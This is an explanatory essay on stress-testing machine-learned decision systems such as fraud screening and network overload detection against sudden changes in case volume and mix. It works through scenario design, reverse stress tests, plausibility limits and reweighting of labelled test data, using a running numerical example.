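# Stress-testing machine-learned decision systems with sudden changes in input volume and mix

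## What is tested, and how a shock differs from an adversarial input

Stress-testing a machine-learned decision system means suddenly changing how many cases reach the system, or what kinds of cases they are, and measuring what happens to its decisions. Banks use such systems to screen card payments for fraud, lenders use them to decide on loans, and network operators use them to spot overloaded cells. Developers usually judge the model inside by its average error on past cases held out of training. That average may not hold when conditions differ from those in which the past cases arose, such as in a week when twice as many cases arrive or half the customers switch from shops to websites.

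*Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing* (Zhao, Xu and Xue, 2026) notes that well-calibrated models of electricity demand made errors several times their usual size during the COVID-19 lockdowns. In February 2021, Winter Storm Uri brought Texas record heating demand, frozen generators and failing sensors, one after another, and load-forecasting models with low error on held-out data had to forecast demand through all three. Because the paper is a position paper, it shows that the problem exists but not how well any given test would have caught it.

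*Volume* is the number of cases that arrive per unit of time, and *mix* is the share of each kind of case among them. A *shock* is a sudden change in either.

### The four parts of the system

A *learned decision system* is a trained model together with the decision rule, capacity and feedback that turn its outputs into actions. The model takes a description of a case, such as the amount, hour and type of shop for a card payment, and returns a score. The decision rule turns the score into an action. Often the rule is a single *threshold*, a score above which the system acts on the case, but fraud departments tend to need more than that. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) uses two thresholds. The system approves payments that score low, blocks payments that score high, and sends the rest to a human analyst. *Capacity* is the number of cases that the people or machines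 behind the model can handle per unit of time. *Feedback* is the effect of the system's decisions on later cases and on the data from which the next version of the model learns.

A change in volume matters because the capacity to review cases is limited. If a system flags every case that scores above a threshold, twice as many cases of the same kinds produce twice as many flags, although the model's error rate stays the same. The effect is different if the number of flags is fixed. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes a card-fraud system that raises a small, fixed number of alerts every day. Doubling the volume in that system leaves the investigators' workload unchanged but halves the share of payments they review.

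Capacity also depends on the servers, which a surge can overload before it overloads the staff. *Load Testing for Machine Learning Model Serving Systems at Scale* (2026) presents a method for finding how much traffic a model's hardware can handle, with trials on 14 models of four architectures. This kind of load test covers only the servers, so a system can pass it even if the reviewers downstream would fall days behind.

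A change in mix affects the model first, because hardly any model is equally good on every kind of case. The decision rule then turns the model's scores into flags, and the number of flags determines how much capacity is needed. The decision rule can fail even when the model still ranks cases quite well. Hussain, Tang and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Diffusion-Based Stress Testing of Overload Monitoring for Resilient Emergency Cellular Networks*. They trained a small neural network to detect overloaded cells in a mobile network, using real traffic records from Milan in which they had multiplied the Internet activity of 40 of the 81 cells by 43.3. On further surges of that sort, the detector's F1, a measure that combines the share of alerts that are right with the share of overloads found, was 99.94%. The researchers then generated subtler surges, with multipliers between 2 and 5.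 Every cell's score was now below the fixed threshold of 0.5, so the detector raised no alerts and its F1 fell to 0%. An overloaded cell still scored higher than a normal one about 89% of the time, and a threshold of about 0.18 would have worked best.

The experiment is small, with only three training runs. The researchers created the overloads themselves and chose the best threshold on the same data they used to report its results. The detector was trained on enormous surges, so it is perhaps unsurprising that it missed modest ones. The lesson about what to test still holds, because someone who had checked only the ranking would have passed a system that, in use, would have raised no alarm during an emergency.

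Feedback is the hardest part to see in a single day's data. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) identifies five places where a decision can affect the process that produced it: who turns up next, what those people are like, what the system can observe about them, how their cases turn out, and which cases end up in the training data. For example, a lender learns about repayment only from people who received a loan. In one of the paper's simulations, a recommender system served two groups of users of almost equal size, one less interested in the recommended item. Users who received no recommendation left, and newcomers tended to resemble those who had stayed. After 10,000 steps, the less interested group had shrunk from 504 users in 1,000 to 89, though nothing outside the system had changed the mix.

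Collecting feedback also takes up the time of the analysts who handle reviews. Deng points out that when an analyst audits a payment the system would have approved automatically, the audit adds to the evidence for later decisions but uses up one of today's reviews. Because the audit helps only once the payment's label arrives, audits are an obvious thing to cut in a surge.

### A running example

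The calculations throughout use an invented fraud-screening system that receives 10,000 card transactions a day, of which 2% are fraudulent. The model flags 80% of the fraudulent transactions and 5% of the legitimate ones. Every flag goes to a human reviewer, and the reviewers can handle 700 flags a day.

In-store payments make up 90% of transactions and online payments 10%. The fraud share and the detection rate are the same in both, but the model flags 4% of legitimate in-store payments and 14% of legitimate online ones.

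| | Transactions | Frauds | Frauds flagged | Legitimate flagged | All flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-store | 9,000 | 180 | 144 | 353 | 497 | 29.0% |
| Online | 1,000 | 20 | 16 | 137 | 153 | 10.4% |
| All | 10,000 | 200 | 160 | 490 | 650 | 24.6% |

*Precision* is the share of flags that turn out to be fraud, here about one in four. The system misses 40 frauds on a normal day. The reviewers could handle 50 more flags than they get. A rise in volume of just under 8% would use up that spare capacity, as would a rise in the online share from 10% to about 15% with the total still at 10,000 and no additional fraud.

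This example is simpler than real payment channels, where fraud in particular would seldom be equally common in shops and on websites. Because of this simplification, only the number of false alarms changes when customers move from shops to websites, so anything that goes wrong afterwards has a single cause.

### Kinds of shift, and what makes one sudden

A *distribution shift* is any difference between the data on which developers built or tested a model and the data it now receives. Write X for the inputs and Y for the outcome. The joint distribution of the two splits in two ways:

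P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X) = P(Y) · P(X | Y)

Each of the standard kinds of shift changes one factor and holds its partner still.

In *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, while the relation between input and outcome, P(Y | X), stays the same. Suppose a clinic uses a model to predict which patients will miss their appointments, and a new housing estate brings in many more young families, who are as likely to miss an appointment as before. The move from shops to websites in the running example is also covariate shift, as long as the payments within each channel stay as they were.

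*Label shift* changes the frequency of the outcomes, P(Y), while the inputs typical of each outcome, P(X | Y), stay the same. Influenza season is the usual example. Suppose 60% of patients with flu and 10% of other patients have a fever, and neither figure changes over the winter. When 5% of visitors have flu, a visitor with a fever has a 24% chance of having it, and when 30% have flu, that chance rises to 72%. Label shift therefore changes the probability of an outcome given an input, P(Y | X), and a model that keeps its autumn probabilities will greatly underestimate the chance that a feverish visitor has flu in January.

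*Concept shift* changes P(Y | X) itself, not merely as a by-product of a new base rate. For example, most emails announcing a parcel used to be genuine, but once scammers copy couriers' notices word for word, an email with the same text is more likely to be a scam than before.

Papers use these terms differently. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses "feature drift" for any change in P(X) and "concept drift" for any change in P(Y | X), fast or slow. The paper also notes that recorded inputs can change when the people behind them have not, which matters to anyone trying to reproduce a shift in a test. In its example, a music service predicts which subscribers will leave, partly from how much they listen. If listening falls, more subscribers will leave. But a failed database join that fills the listening column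 with zeros can produce much the same records, even though the subscribers are as loyal as before.

A pure change in volume does not appear in the formula. If the number of cases of every kind doubles, P(X, Y) is unchanged and the model, judged case by case, does as well as before. Methods that test only for distribution shift will therefore not detect the increase, even as the queue grows. The exception is models whose inputs count recent activity, such as the number of payments on a card in the past hour or the traffic in each cell of the Milan network, because higher volume changes those inputs.

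A shock is faster than slow drift, and its speed is best judged against how quickly the system can adjust. That depends on how fast labels come back, how fast developers can retrain the model, and how fast a manager can bring in more reviewers. A shift over a year is drift for a bank that retrains monthly, while a shift over a weekend is a shock for nearly everyone. Fraud labels come back slowly. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) reports that, in a real detection system, the bank had blocked only 1% of the defrauded cards within an hour of the first fraud, and 30% within a day. A one-day shock could therefore be over before most of the evidence about it exists.

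Closer monitoring doesn't fully solve this. Deng proves that no procedure using only the inputs and labels received so far can guarantee the current error rate of automated decisions without assuming something about the labels still outstanding. Deng compares two cases with identical records to date, one where every automated decision still awaiting its label is right and one where they are all wrong. A procedure that uses only those records must give the same result in both cases. This is a good reason to test shocks beforehand on *reference data*, labelled data from before the shock on which performance is known. Such a test assumes that the old labels still fit the new conditions, but the tester can at least state and debate that assumption in advance.

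### The contrast with adversarial inputs

Shock tests try to make a model fail, as does a large body of research on adversarial attacks, but the two mostly look for different failures. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a taxonomy of these attacks. Its 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, defines an adversarial example as a "modified testing sample" that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave. Making such inputs is an *evasion attack*. The taxonomy expressly excludes failures that arise from flaws in design or implementation without an adversary, such as plain inaccuracy. Most of the failures a shock test looks for are of this excluded kind.

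An *adversarial input* is a single input crafted to make a model err. A thief with a stolen card who sets off an alarm with a 900-euro purchase at three in the morning, for example, might try a crude adversarial input next, such as a 400-euro purchase at noon. A shock changes the volume or mix of cases without altering the individual cases. During a surge on the Friday before Christmas, every payment may be ordinary and of a sort the model has seen thousands of times.

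An adversarial input also differs from a shock in that an attacker chooses it to defeat a particular model. Vassilev and colleagues classify attackers by how much they know, from full access to the model's internals down to the ability to send queries and read the answers, and they note that recent query-only attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Nobody designs most shocks, and a holiday, a competitor's outage or a closed high street would occur whichever model the bank had bought. A tester has to choose which of these to simulate, but can do so from knowledge of the business and keep the same list when the bank replaces the model. Zhao and colleagues make this a formal requirement for tests of forecasting systems. They say each parameter of a scenario should be a quantity that an expert in the field would recognise, such as the size or duration of a surge, which excludes parameters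 like the step size of a gradient-based attack.

Without a limit, both kinds of test are trivial, since any model fails on nonsense. The usual limit for adversarial inputs is a small distance from a real input. For example, an attacker may change each pixel in a photograph of a stop sign so slightly that a person still sees the same sign. In practice the limit is looser. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 images that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred their images without using optimisation. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) points out that images also vary naturally, without any attacker, in ways that no small bounded perturbation can capture, though its proposed remedy still alters one input at a time.

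The shocks used in a test must be plausible. A lockdown can move a population very far from its starting point, so distance doesn't show whether a shock is plausible. Nobody has a formula for what could happen, so the tester must justify each shock using past events and knowledge of how the business works. This makes shock tests more relevant than attacks within a fixed distance but less clearly defined, and two competent testers can disagree about how extreme the shocks should be.

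Finally, the failures differ. An attacker wants one wrong answer, which would matter little in the running example because the system misses 40 frauds even on a good day. A shock test measures a rate, a queue or a cost, such as precision falling from 24.6%, flags rising above 700, or customers waiting. It can even find a serious failure in which the model makes no new kind of mistake but the reviewers run out of hours.

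Success on one kind of test should therefore be a poor predictor of success on the other, and the evidence is at least consistent with that. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) discusses an earlier finding that adversarial training, in which developers add crafted inputs to the training data, can make a model worse under distribution shift. The paper illustrates such a shift with a model trained on data in which 95% of cases show a misleading correlation, then tested on balanced data. It also identifies some conditions in which adversarial perturbations help. Because the effect can go either way, a team that has used adversarial training should not assume that it protects against shocks, or that it does harm, without testing.

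### Three hard cases

The contrast works well for stickers on stop signs and for Christmas shopping. Some cases sit less comfortably.

An adversary may flood a system with requests to choke it, but this changes the volume of input, and the system fails because requests queue up. Vassilev and colleagues include attacks on availability, which deliberately disrupt other users' timely access to a system. Among these are energy-latency attacks, whose inputs increase the computation a model needs. They assign attacks on the platform under the model to ordinary cybersecurity, and a flood of ordinary requests seems to belong there.

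An attacker who crafts payments to be flagged needs far fewer of them to flood the review queue. Using up the 50 spare reviews in the running example would take about 1,000 legitimate payments in the usual mix, because the model flags only 5%. If every payment were designed to be flagged, 50 would be enough, and the attacker could then submit real frauds that would wait behind a growing backlog. The attack is limited by the attacker's budget, not by distance or everyday plausibility. It seems best to split the work between two tests. A security test should measure how easily an outsider can produce cases that get flagged. A shock test can then take the resulting number of flags as given and examine how the rest of the system handles them, regardless of whether they come from a gang or a sale.

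**Applicants who adapt to a known rule.** Pagan and colleagues discuss a college that publishes its admission rule. Applicants may respond by studying and arriving better prepared, or by training for the entrance test, which raises their scores but not their preparation. Borrowers can likewise open several lines of credit to improve their records without becoming any more able to repay. Like an adversary, each person knows the rule and changes one input on purpose. But thousands do it at once, without coordination and usually without wanting the model to err, and the college notices that a given score no longer predicts what it used to.

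If only the scores improve, the change is concept shift. If preparation improves too, it is closer to covariate shift, because there are more strong applicants but what makes an applicant strong has not changed. (Pagan and colleagues concede that the literature often blurs the two.) Most adaptation is gradual and counts as drift, but it becomes a shock when the rule leaks or a popular website explains it overnight. A shock test can handle this case if the tester does not treat the shift as independent of the decision rule. If the college responds by raising its threshold, applicants adapt again, and a scenario written for the old threshold no longer applies.

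A tester can use an optimiser to search a set of real, labelled cases for the mix on which the system does worst. Every input is genuine and unaltered, but the choice of mix is as adversarial as any attacker's, because the search uses the model's own errors as its guide. The nearest entry in the NIST taxonomy is the functional attack, which an attacker optimises for a whole set of data at once, as with a single pattern of noise that makes a classifier misclassify most images. Unlike reweighting real cases, though, a functional attack modifies the inputs.

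The search resembles a shock test on three of the four points, because it changes a population, plausibility must limit it, and failure shows up as a rate or a queue. Only the way of choosing the change is adversarial. It therefore seems reasonable to count the search as a shock test, but the plausibility limit needs close attention because an optimiser does not check whether a scenario could happen. If it maximised flags in the running example by altering the channel shares, it would return a day of only online payments, with 1,532 flags for 700 places. That scenario is absurd for a supermarket chain on a normal Tuesday, but roughly right if the government has just closed the shops.

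## Choosing the shocks: source, size, speed and warning

A day of only online payments may be a reasonable test, depending on how well the tester can justify it. The tester should write down that justification before the test begins. A *scenario* is a written specification of a shock: what changes, by how much, how fast, for how long and with what warning. Testers can replay a past shock, invent one that could happen, or start from an unacceptable outcome and work out what might cause it.

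### Replaying a past shock

A shock taken from a past event is known to be possible, and it includes details that few testers would think to invent. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the alerts from a widely used model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Between three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases and three weeks after, the number of patients fell 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, while daily alerts rose 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

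A planner who expected alerts to fall in proportion to patient numbers would have prepared for about 620 a day, less than half the actual number. The hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. Sicker patients should produce more correct alerts as well as more false ones, and Wong and colleagues did not check which alerts were correct, so the study doesn't show that the model got worse. Either way, nurses had more alerts to handle, and the University of Michigan switched its alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained of too many.

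The weekly counts can guide the speed and length of a test. One week after the week of the first case, patient numbers had dropped by 13% but alerts had barely changed. Alerts then climbed for another month, to 1,504 a day, long after patient numbers had levelled off. A one-week test modelled on this event would have ended before alerts rose much.

Instacart, an American grocery-delivery company, had a faster shock in the same month. Its model predicts whether an item will be on the shelf of a particular store. According to *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* (Vanian, 2020), the company's measure of how many items shoppers found in a store fell from 93% to 61% from mid-March, as customers went from buying toilet paper occasionally to emptying the shelves almost overnight. Instacart began training the model on up to ten days of data instead of several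 weeks, and rescoring items every hour instead of every three. By June the measure was back to about 85%.

A tester cannot recreate this shock from the drop to 61%, which measures the damage to one company's model. The tester would need to know how the orders changed, store by store. Giving toilet paper more weight in February's orders would not help either, because those records would still show it in stock. The relation between item and availability had changed, which makes this largely concept shift.

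A more recent case is curl, an open-source program for transferring data, which used to pay outsiders who reported security flaws. In slides for a 2026 talk, Stenberg, curl's lead developer, estimated that 30–70% of submissions were worthless AI-generated reports. He noted that the exact rate was hard to assess and that the problem had not existed two years earlier. LWN, a news site for free software, reports that curl ended the payments in January 2026 because of the volume. If genuine reports kept arriving at their old rate, total volume rose to 1.4 times its former level at the 30% estimate, or 3.3 times at the 70% estimate. The range is wide, but a tester can run both values.

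People screened curl's reports, so the case can supply a shock for a test but doesn't show how any model would perform. It would suit a test of a model that sorts bug reports, job applications or conference papers. Two years is slow for a shock, though, and a tester who compresses the build-up into a week should say so. The senders also adapted, so a test would be too easy if the unwanted cases stayed the same after the operator responded. Stenberg added a form on which reporters had to declare any use of AI, and LWN reports that it worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting to it. Banning people failed because they could open a new account the next day.

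Past shocks are also scarce. Zhao and colleagues point out that serious failures break systems and so leave too few records to test a model across a range of severities.

### Inventing one

An invented scenario can cover events that haven't happened, at any size the tester chooses. But an event changes many things, and the tester specifies only one or two. For example, if the tester of the fraud-screening system specifies only that the online share doubles to 20%, it is unclear what happens to the total number of payments.

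A bank may model hundreds of economic quantities but want to stress only a few, so it must choose values for the rest. It can leave them at their latest values, set them to their long-run averages, set them to their expected values given the stressed quantities, or draw them at random from their distribution given the stressed quantities. In *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios*, Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues (2009) prove that using the expected values is as plausible as drawing at random, and that no other choice is more plausible, if the quantities follow an elliptical distribution, a family that includes the normal distribution.

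In the running example, keeping the total at 10,000 means that any failure must come from the mix. But if days with many online payments have usually been busy days, 10,000 is too low to be realistic. It seems sensible to run the scenario at 10,000 to find the cause of any failure, then again at a realistic higher total to estimate the damage.

### Working back from failure

Banks and their supervisors also use the *reverse stress test*, in which they fix a bad outcome first and then look for a scenario that would produce it. In *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026), the European Central Bank (ECB) reports on such a test of 110 banks it supervises. Each bank had to describe a geopolitical crisis that would lower its core capital ratio (its best-quality capital as a share of its risk-weighted assets) by at least three percentage points. The ECB based that figure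 on past losses. In years when national banking sectors in the EU lost capital over the past 15 to 20 years, the median loss was 2.25 to 2.5 points.

The banks responded with scenarios involving wars, sanctions, cyberattacks and broken supply chains, and about a quarter of the banks named a conflict in the Middle East. A single scenario written by the supervisor for every bank would have missed much of this, because a shock that ruins one bank may barely affect another.

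In fraud screening, the method might start from the outcome "more flags than the reviewers can handle". The small rises in volume or online share calculated earlier for the running example would cause this, and so would an illness that kept a little over 7% of the reviewers at home. A tester who started by listing what could happen to the payments might never think of the reviewers' health.

A reverse stress test does not show how likely its scenario is. The ECB asked each bank for the crisis most relevant to it, explicitly not the most likely one. It then compared the severity of the scenarios with historical data and found that some banks needed much larger shocks than others to reach the target. According to the ECB, an implausibly severe scenario may mean that the bank carries little risk or that its models barely respond to worsening conditions. A fraud team faces the same ambiguity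 if its system survives a tenfold surge in simulation, because the system may be robust or the simulation may not include reviewers. One way to find out is to replay a small past shock with a known result.

The exercise also showed how easily people overrate their own remedies. Fifty-nine percent of the banks planned to suspend or cut dividends and 40% planned to sell portfolios of assets, but the ECB warned that such measures may work less well when many banks take them at once. Similarly, a fraud team that counts on hiring temporary reviewers during a national sale may find that other banks have already called the same agency. The ECB let banks assume only the government support that governments had already approved. A test of a decision system should likewise count only help that has already been arranged.

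### Severe but still plausible

Testers can break a system by making the shock larger, but managers can then dismiss the result as unrealistic. A mild shock is easy to believe but may not reveal any weaknesses. Figueres, Montero Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess the severity of adverse scenarios*, call both severity and plausibility crucial for interpreting a stress test and for its credibility.

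Breuer and colleagues deal with the conflict by fixing plausibility first. They measure how far a scenario lies from normal conditions with the Mahalanobis distance:

d(r) = √[(r − μ)ᵀ · Cov⁻¹ · (r − μ)]

The vector r lists the values in the scenario, μ lists their averages, and Cov is the covariance matrix, which records how much each quantity varies and which ones tend to move together. The distance d(r) is roughly the number of standard deviations between the scenario and the average. A move that goes against the usual correlations gets a larger distance than an equally big move that follows them. The tester chooses a limit k, and a computer searches all scenarios with d(r) ≤ k for the most harmful one.

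Suppose that in the running example the standard deviation on ordinary days is 800 payments for volume and 1 percentage point for the online share, and that the correlation between them is 0.5. Allowing for the correlation, a day with 11,600 payments and 12% online lies 2.3 standard deviations from the average. A day with 11,600 payments and 8% online lies 4.0 away, although each quantity has moved just as far from its own average. Under a normal distribution, about one day in 14 would lie further out than the first, and about one in 3,000 further out than the second. The more plausible day is also the more harmful, with 777 flags against 731. A search at the same distance of 2.3 finds a slightly worse day, with about 11,800 payments, 11.5% online and 785 flags.

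Searching for the worst scenario is hardly worthwhile if it yields only eight more flags. It is more useful when a system has a weakness that nobody suspected, as in the loan portfolios that Breuer and colleagues tested. Each was worth €1 million and had an expected yearly profit of about €16,000. They first tried a hand-picked scenario, a 3% fall in national output, which lay 5.42 standard deviations out. For loans in Swiss francs to lower-rated borrowers, the expected profit fell by only €51. The worst scenario at the same distance turned it into a loss of €98,101, because a much stronger franc would leave borrowers owing more than they could pay. The gap was far smaller for loans in euros, with a profit of €14,249 in the hand-picked scenario and €13,291 in the worst one.

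The direction of the worst shock also depended on the size limit. For franc loans to better-rated borrowers, the worst scenario within four standard deviations was a weaker franc, which only reduced the bank's margin. Within six standard deviations, it was a stronger franc, with a loss of €135,203. Someone who had tested moderate shocks and extrapolated would have guarded against a fall in the franc instead of a rise.

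Breuer and colleagues reject the alternative of limiting the search by probability, for instance to the central region that holds 95% of all outcomes, because the result then depends on how many risk factors the tester uses. In an example they cite, two risk managers study the same bonds, one with 150 risk factors and the other with 310, and the one with 310 calculates a maximum loss 1.4 times as high.

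The distance also has a weakness, because its averages and correlations come from past data. The search includes combinations that have never occurred, which Breuer and colleagues say overcomes the bias towards history, but past data still determine how far away each combination seems. They estimated that a 3% fall in output was an extreme event, yet the euro-area economy shrank by more than 4% in 2009, the year the paper appeared.

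The choice of which days count as normal matters just as much. A day with 15,000 payments, 30% of them online, could be an ordinary November sale, even though it lies about 20 standard deviations from normal using the standard deviations above. This distance shows how unusual a day is only when the day comes from the same conditions as the data, so the tester should measure a sale against past sales. A first lockdown has no earlier ones to compare it with, so the tester has to argue from how the business works.

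### Making the settings explicit

Zhao and colleagues want testers to publish the settings of every shock along with the model's error. They classify robustness tests for forecasting models by whether the tester samples the disturbance from a distribution or designs it, and by whether the disturbance has structure, such as a shape in time, a link between variables or a chain of causes.

| | Sampled | Constructed |
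|---|---|---|
| Without structure | Random noise, randomly missing values | Adversarial inputs within a small distance |
| With structure | Shifts observed in data from a later period | Scenario-based stress tests |

Tests on later data come closest to scenario-based tests, but they show only how the model performed under the shift that occurred, so they can't show how it would have performed if that shift had been twice as large.

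To construct a shock, Zhao and colleagues apply what they call a failure operator to clean data:

X̃ = φ(X; Θ)

X is the original data, φ is the procedure that alters it, Θ is the list of settings, and X̃ is the stressed data. In the running example, φ could draw from stored records of in-store and online payments, and Θ could hold the new volume, the new online share and the number of days. The tester calculates a difficulty score for each case from Θ and reports the average error separately for each Θ, because a single average would hide the settings at which the model fails.

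The settings must meet four requirements. They must be quantities that an expert would recognise, and they must combine, so that a tester can add a failed sensor to a surge in demand without starting again. They must also describe a mechanism, such as what triggers a sudden jump, how it spreads and how quickly it fades, rather than the probability that it occurs. Finally, difficulty must rise predictably with the settings, so that the tester can build a series of increasingly severe tests.

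Specifying the mechanism behind a shock is the hardest requirement to meet. A sale and a lockdown might both bring the online share to 30%, but with quite different people making the payments, and a procedure that only resamples by channel treats the two as the same event. A series of increasingly large shocks is easier to build and very useful, as long as nobody assumes that the largest shock is the hardest to handle. The overload detector for Milan's mobile network, for example, caught the enormous surges but missed the modest ones.

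Zhao and colleagues also answer three objections. One is that larger forecasting models will have seen so many disasters in training that nobody will need to construct them for tests. They reply that remembering past extremes is different from coping with new ones, and that a good score on a famous blackout can't show whether a model remembered the event or could cope with a new one. The reply is reasonable, but the paper reports no experiment, so it remains unclear how much scale helps.

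Others object that invented disasters are less real than recorded ones. Zhao and colleagues judge a scenario by whether it preserves the structure of a real failure, and they note that self-driving car developers routinely test on generated scenarios. But a tester can check that structure only against events that happened. Zhao and colleagues seem to accept this limit, since they call for shared catalogues of scenarios calibrated to documented failures. In practice, testers need both invented scenarios and replays of recorded events.

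The remaining objection is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it. Developers who know the settings will tune their models to them. Zhao and colleagues propose publishing the kinds of settings but withholding some combinations, and they argue that secrecy would hide such tuning without preventing it. Their proposal may work for a public benchmark, but inside a company the people who write the test often have to pass it, so someone outside the model team should keep the withheld combinations.

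### Warning

Warning is the time between when somebody who can act on a shock learns of it and when it starts. Managers may know the date of a sale months ahead, but they get no notice of a competitor's outage. Warning helps only if people can use it, for example to move reviewers' holidays. The test has to give them the same warning they would have in a real shock.

Kazemzadeh and Naderi (2026), in *Phorecaster 365*, make this last point for forecasts of medicine sales. Their design stores two dates for every promotion: when it runs and when the forecasting system could first have known of it. A test is easier than the real problem if it gives the system the promotion's actual details instead of what was planned at the time. The same mistake is easy to make in fraud screening. If the managers know the date of a sale but not its size, the simulated staff plan must not use the size.

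### The scenario sheet

Kazemzadeh and Naderi also pair each stress condition with the behaviour they expect from the system before any test. For example, if sales change in one region and hold steady elsewhere, the system should detect the local problem rather than rely on the overall average. They acknowledge that artificial stresses can show how a system responds but not how often such events occur, and nobody has yet tested their design on real data. Still, writing down the expected behaviour first takes almost no effort, and the sheet below does so for the running example.

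| Entry | November sale |
|---|---|
| Source | Invented, with sizes to be checked against records of earlier sales |
| Quantity changed | Total volume and online share; within each channel, the fraud share and the model's flag rates stay the same |
| Size | From 10,000 to 15,000 transactions a day, and from 10% to 30% online; repeat with half and with twice these increases |
| Onset | Overnight, at full size from the first morning |
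| Duration | Four days, then straight back to normal |
| Warning | Managers know the date six weeks ahead but not the size; repeat with no warning |
| Combination with other faults | Repeat with a fifth of the reviewers off sick, which cuts capacity from 700 to 560 flags a day |
| Failure criterion | A backlog of more than 1,400 flags at any time, or any backlog left 14 days after the sale |

The tester should run the changes in volume and mix separately before running them together. The larger volume alone produces 975 flags a day and the new mix alone produces 846, compared with 650 on a normal day. Adding the two increases to the normal figure gives 1,171, but the combined shock produces 1,269 because the extra customers are mostly the kind the model flags more often. Breuer and colleagues found a larger effect of this kind in one of their franc portfolios, where about a third of the worst-case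 loss appeared only when several quantities moved at once.

Halving the increases gives 935 flags a day and doubling them gives 2,084, so even the mildest version exceeds the reviewers' capacity of 700. Whether that version also breaks the system depends on the backlog and how long it takes to clear.

The constant fraud share is the entry most open to challenge. Thieves may well prefer a busy weekend, and a tester who believes so should write a separate scenario with more fraud, to keep the effect of the fraud separate from the effect of the crowd.

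The failure criterion needs to be based on something outside the test. The limit here, 1,400 flags, is two days' work for the full team, which would suit a bank that promises customers an answer within two days. The tester and the managers should agree on the limit before anyone sees a result, because a manager who knows that the backlog reached 1,500 can easily persuade himself that the limit should have been 1,600.

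## Changing the mix of cases in a labelled test set

The change in mix is the easiest part of a scenario to run, because it needs only the model, its threshold and the reference data, and doesn't disturb the live system. The tester changes how much each stored payment counts until the data match the scenario's mix, without altering the payments themselves.

### The procedure

1. Choose the groups or outcomes whose shares will change, such as in-store and online payments, or fraudulent and legitimate ones.
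2. Take their new shares from the scenario.
3. Reweight or resample the reference data to match those shares.
4. Keep the model and the threshold fixed.
5. Recompute the error rates, the number of flags and the cost.
6. Repeat with smaller and larger shocks.

To reweight the data, the tester gives each case in group g the weight

w_g = q_g / p_g

where p_g is the group's share of the reference data and q_g is its share in the scenario. The weighted estimate of an error rate is

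Ê = Σ wᵢeᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where eᵢ is 1 if the system gets case i wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Summing over legitimate payments alone gives the false-flag rate. Replacing eᵢ with the cost of each decision gives the average cost.

To resample, the tester draws stored cases at random until the shares match the intended mix. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) describes the usual method for varying the mix of outcomes, the artificial prevalence protocol. The tester draws many test sets from the same labelled data, with the share of positive cases set at 0%, 5%, 10% and so on up to 100%. The paper's experiments with Amazon reviews used 50 test sets of 500 reviews at each setting, which shows how much the results vary by chance.

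Critics object that many of these shares are unrealistic. The alternative is to divide time-stamped data into periods and use the natural changes in mix between them, but González and colleagues point out that suitable data are rare and the changes are sometimes small. A tester with a scenario sheet can keep the grid of shares and stop it at the largest plausible shock.

If a shock would bring in customers the bank has never served, the tester needs labelled data from elsewhere. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) simulates this kind of change by blending two labelled datasets in gradually changing proportions. It draws a new sample of 250 cases for each of 100 test sets.

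Reweighting is usually better for estimating an error rate, because it uses every case and gives the same answer each time. Resampling is better for running the rest of the system, such as a simulated review queue, which needs whole payments rather than fractional weights. Neither method updates inputs that count recent activity, such as the number of payments on a card in the past hour.

Keeping the threshold fixed shows how the system would perform at the start of the shock, before anyone has adjusted it. The tester can try a new threshold as a remedy in a separate run.

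### Two shocks with almost the same queue

Suppose that online payments in the running example rise from 10% to 40%, with the total still at 10,000. Each stored online payment gets a weight of 0.4 / 0.1 = 4, and each in-store payment gets 0.6 / 0.9 = 0.667. The false-flag rate becomes

0.6 × 4% + 0.4 × 14% = 8%

If the channels instead keep their old shares and fraud rises from 2% to 6%, each stored fraud gets a weight of 3 and each legitimate payment a weight of 0.94 / 0.98 = 0.959. The false-flag rate stays at 5%, but there are 600 frauds, and the model flags 480 of them.

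| | Normal day | Online payments at 40% | Fraud at 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds flagged | 160 | 160 | 480 |
| Legitimate payments flagged | 490 | 784 | 470 |
| All flags | 650 | 944 | 950 |
| Precision | 24.6% | 16.9% | 50.5% |
| Frauds missed | 40 | 40 | 120 |

Both shocks produce more flags than the reviewers can handle, and a manager could not tell them apart from the length of the queue alone. But they call for different responses. If the extra payments are online, the extra flags are all false alarms, and a higher threshold for online payments might be reasonable. If fraud has tripled, half the flags are correct, and raising the threshold would let more fraud through when fraud is already high.

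The two changes also differ in cost. Even if the reviewers could check every flag, the rise in online payments would add 294 false alarms, while the rise in fraud would add 80 missed frauds and remove 20 false alarms. The rise in fraud is therefore more expensive if one missed fraud costs more than about four false alarms, as it surely does at most banks.

Estimating the new fraud share from the number of flags works badly. González and colleagues tested this method, which they call *classify and count*, on their reviews. The estimate was off by an average of 3.5 percentage points when the share of positive reviews was the same as in training, and by 21 points when the share was 60 points higher or lower. Other methods corrected most of this error, but many that coped with label shift were not necessarily robust to other kinds of shift. The reviewers' findings are a better guide. Among the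 first 50 flags, they would find about 8 frauds after the rise in online payments and about 25 after the rise in fraud.

### What must stay the same

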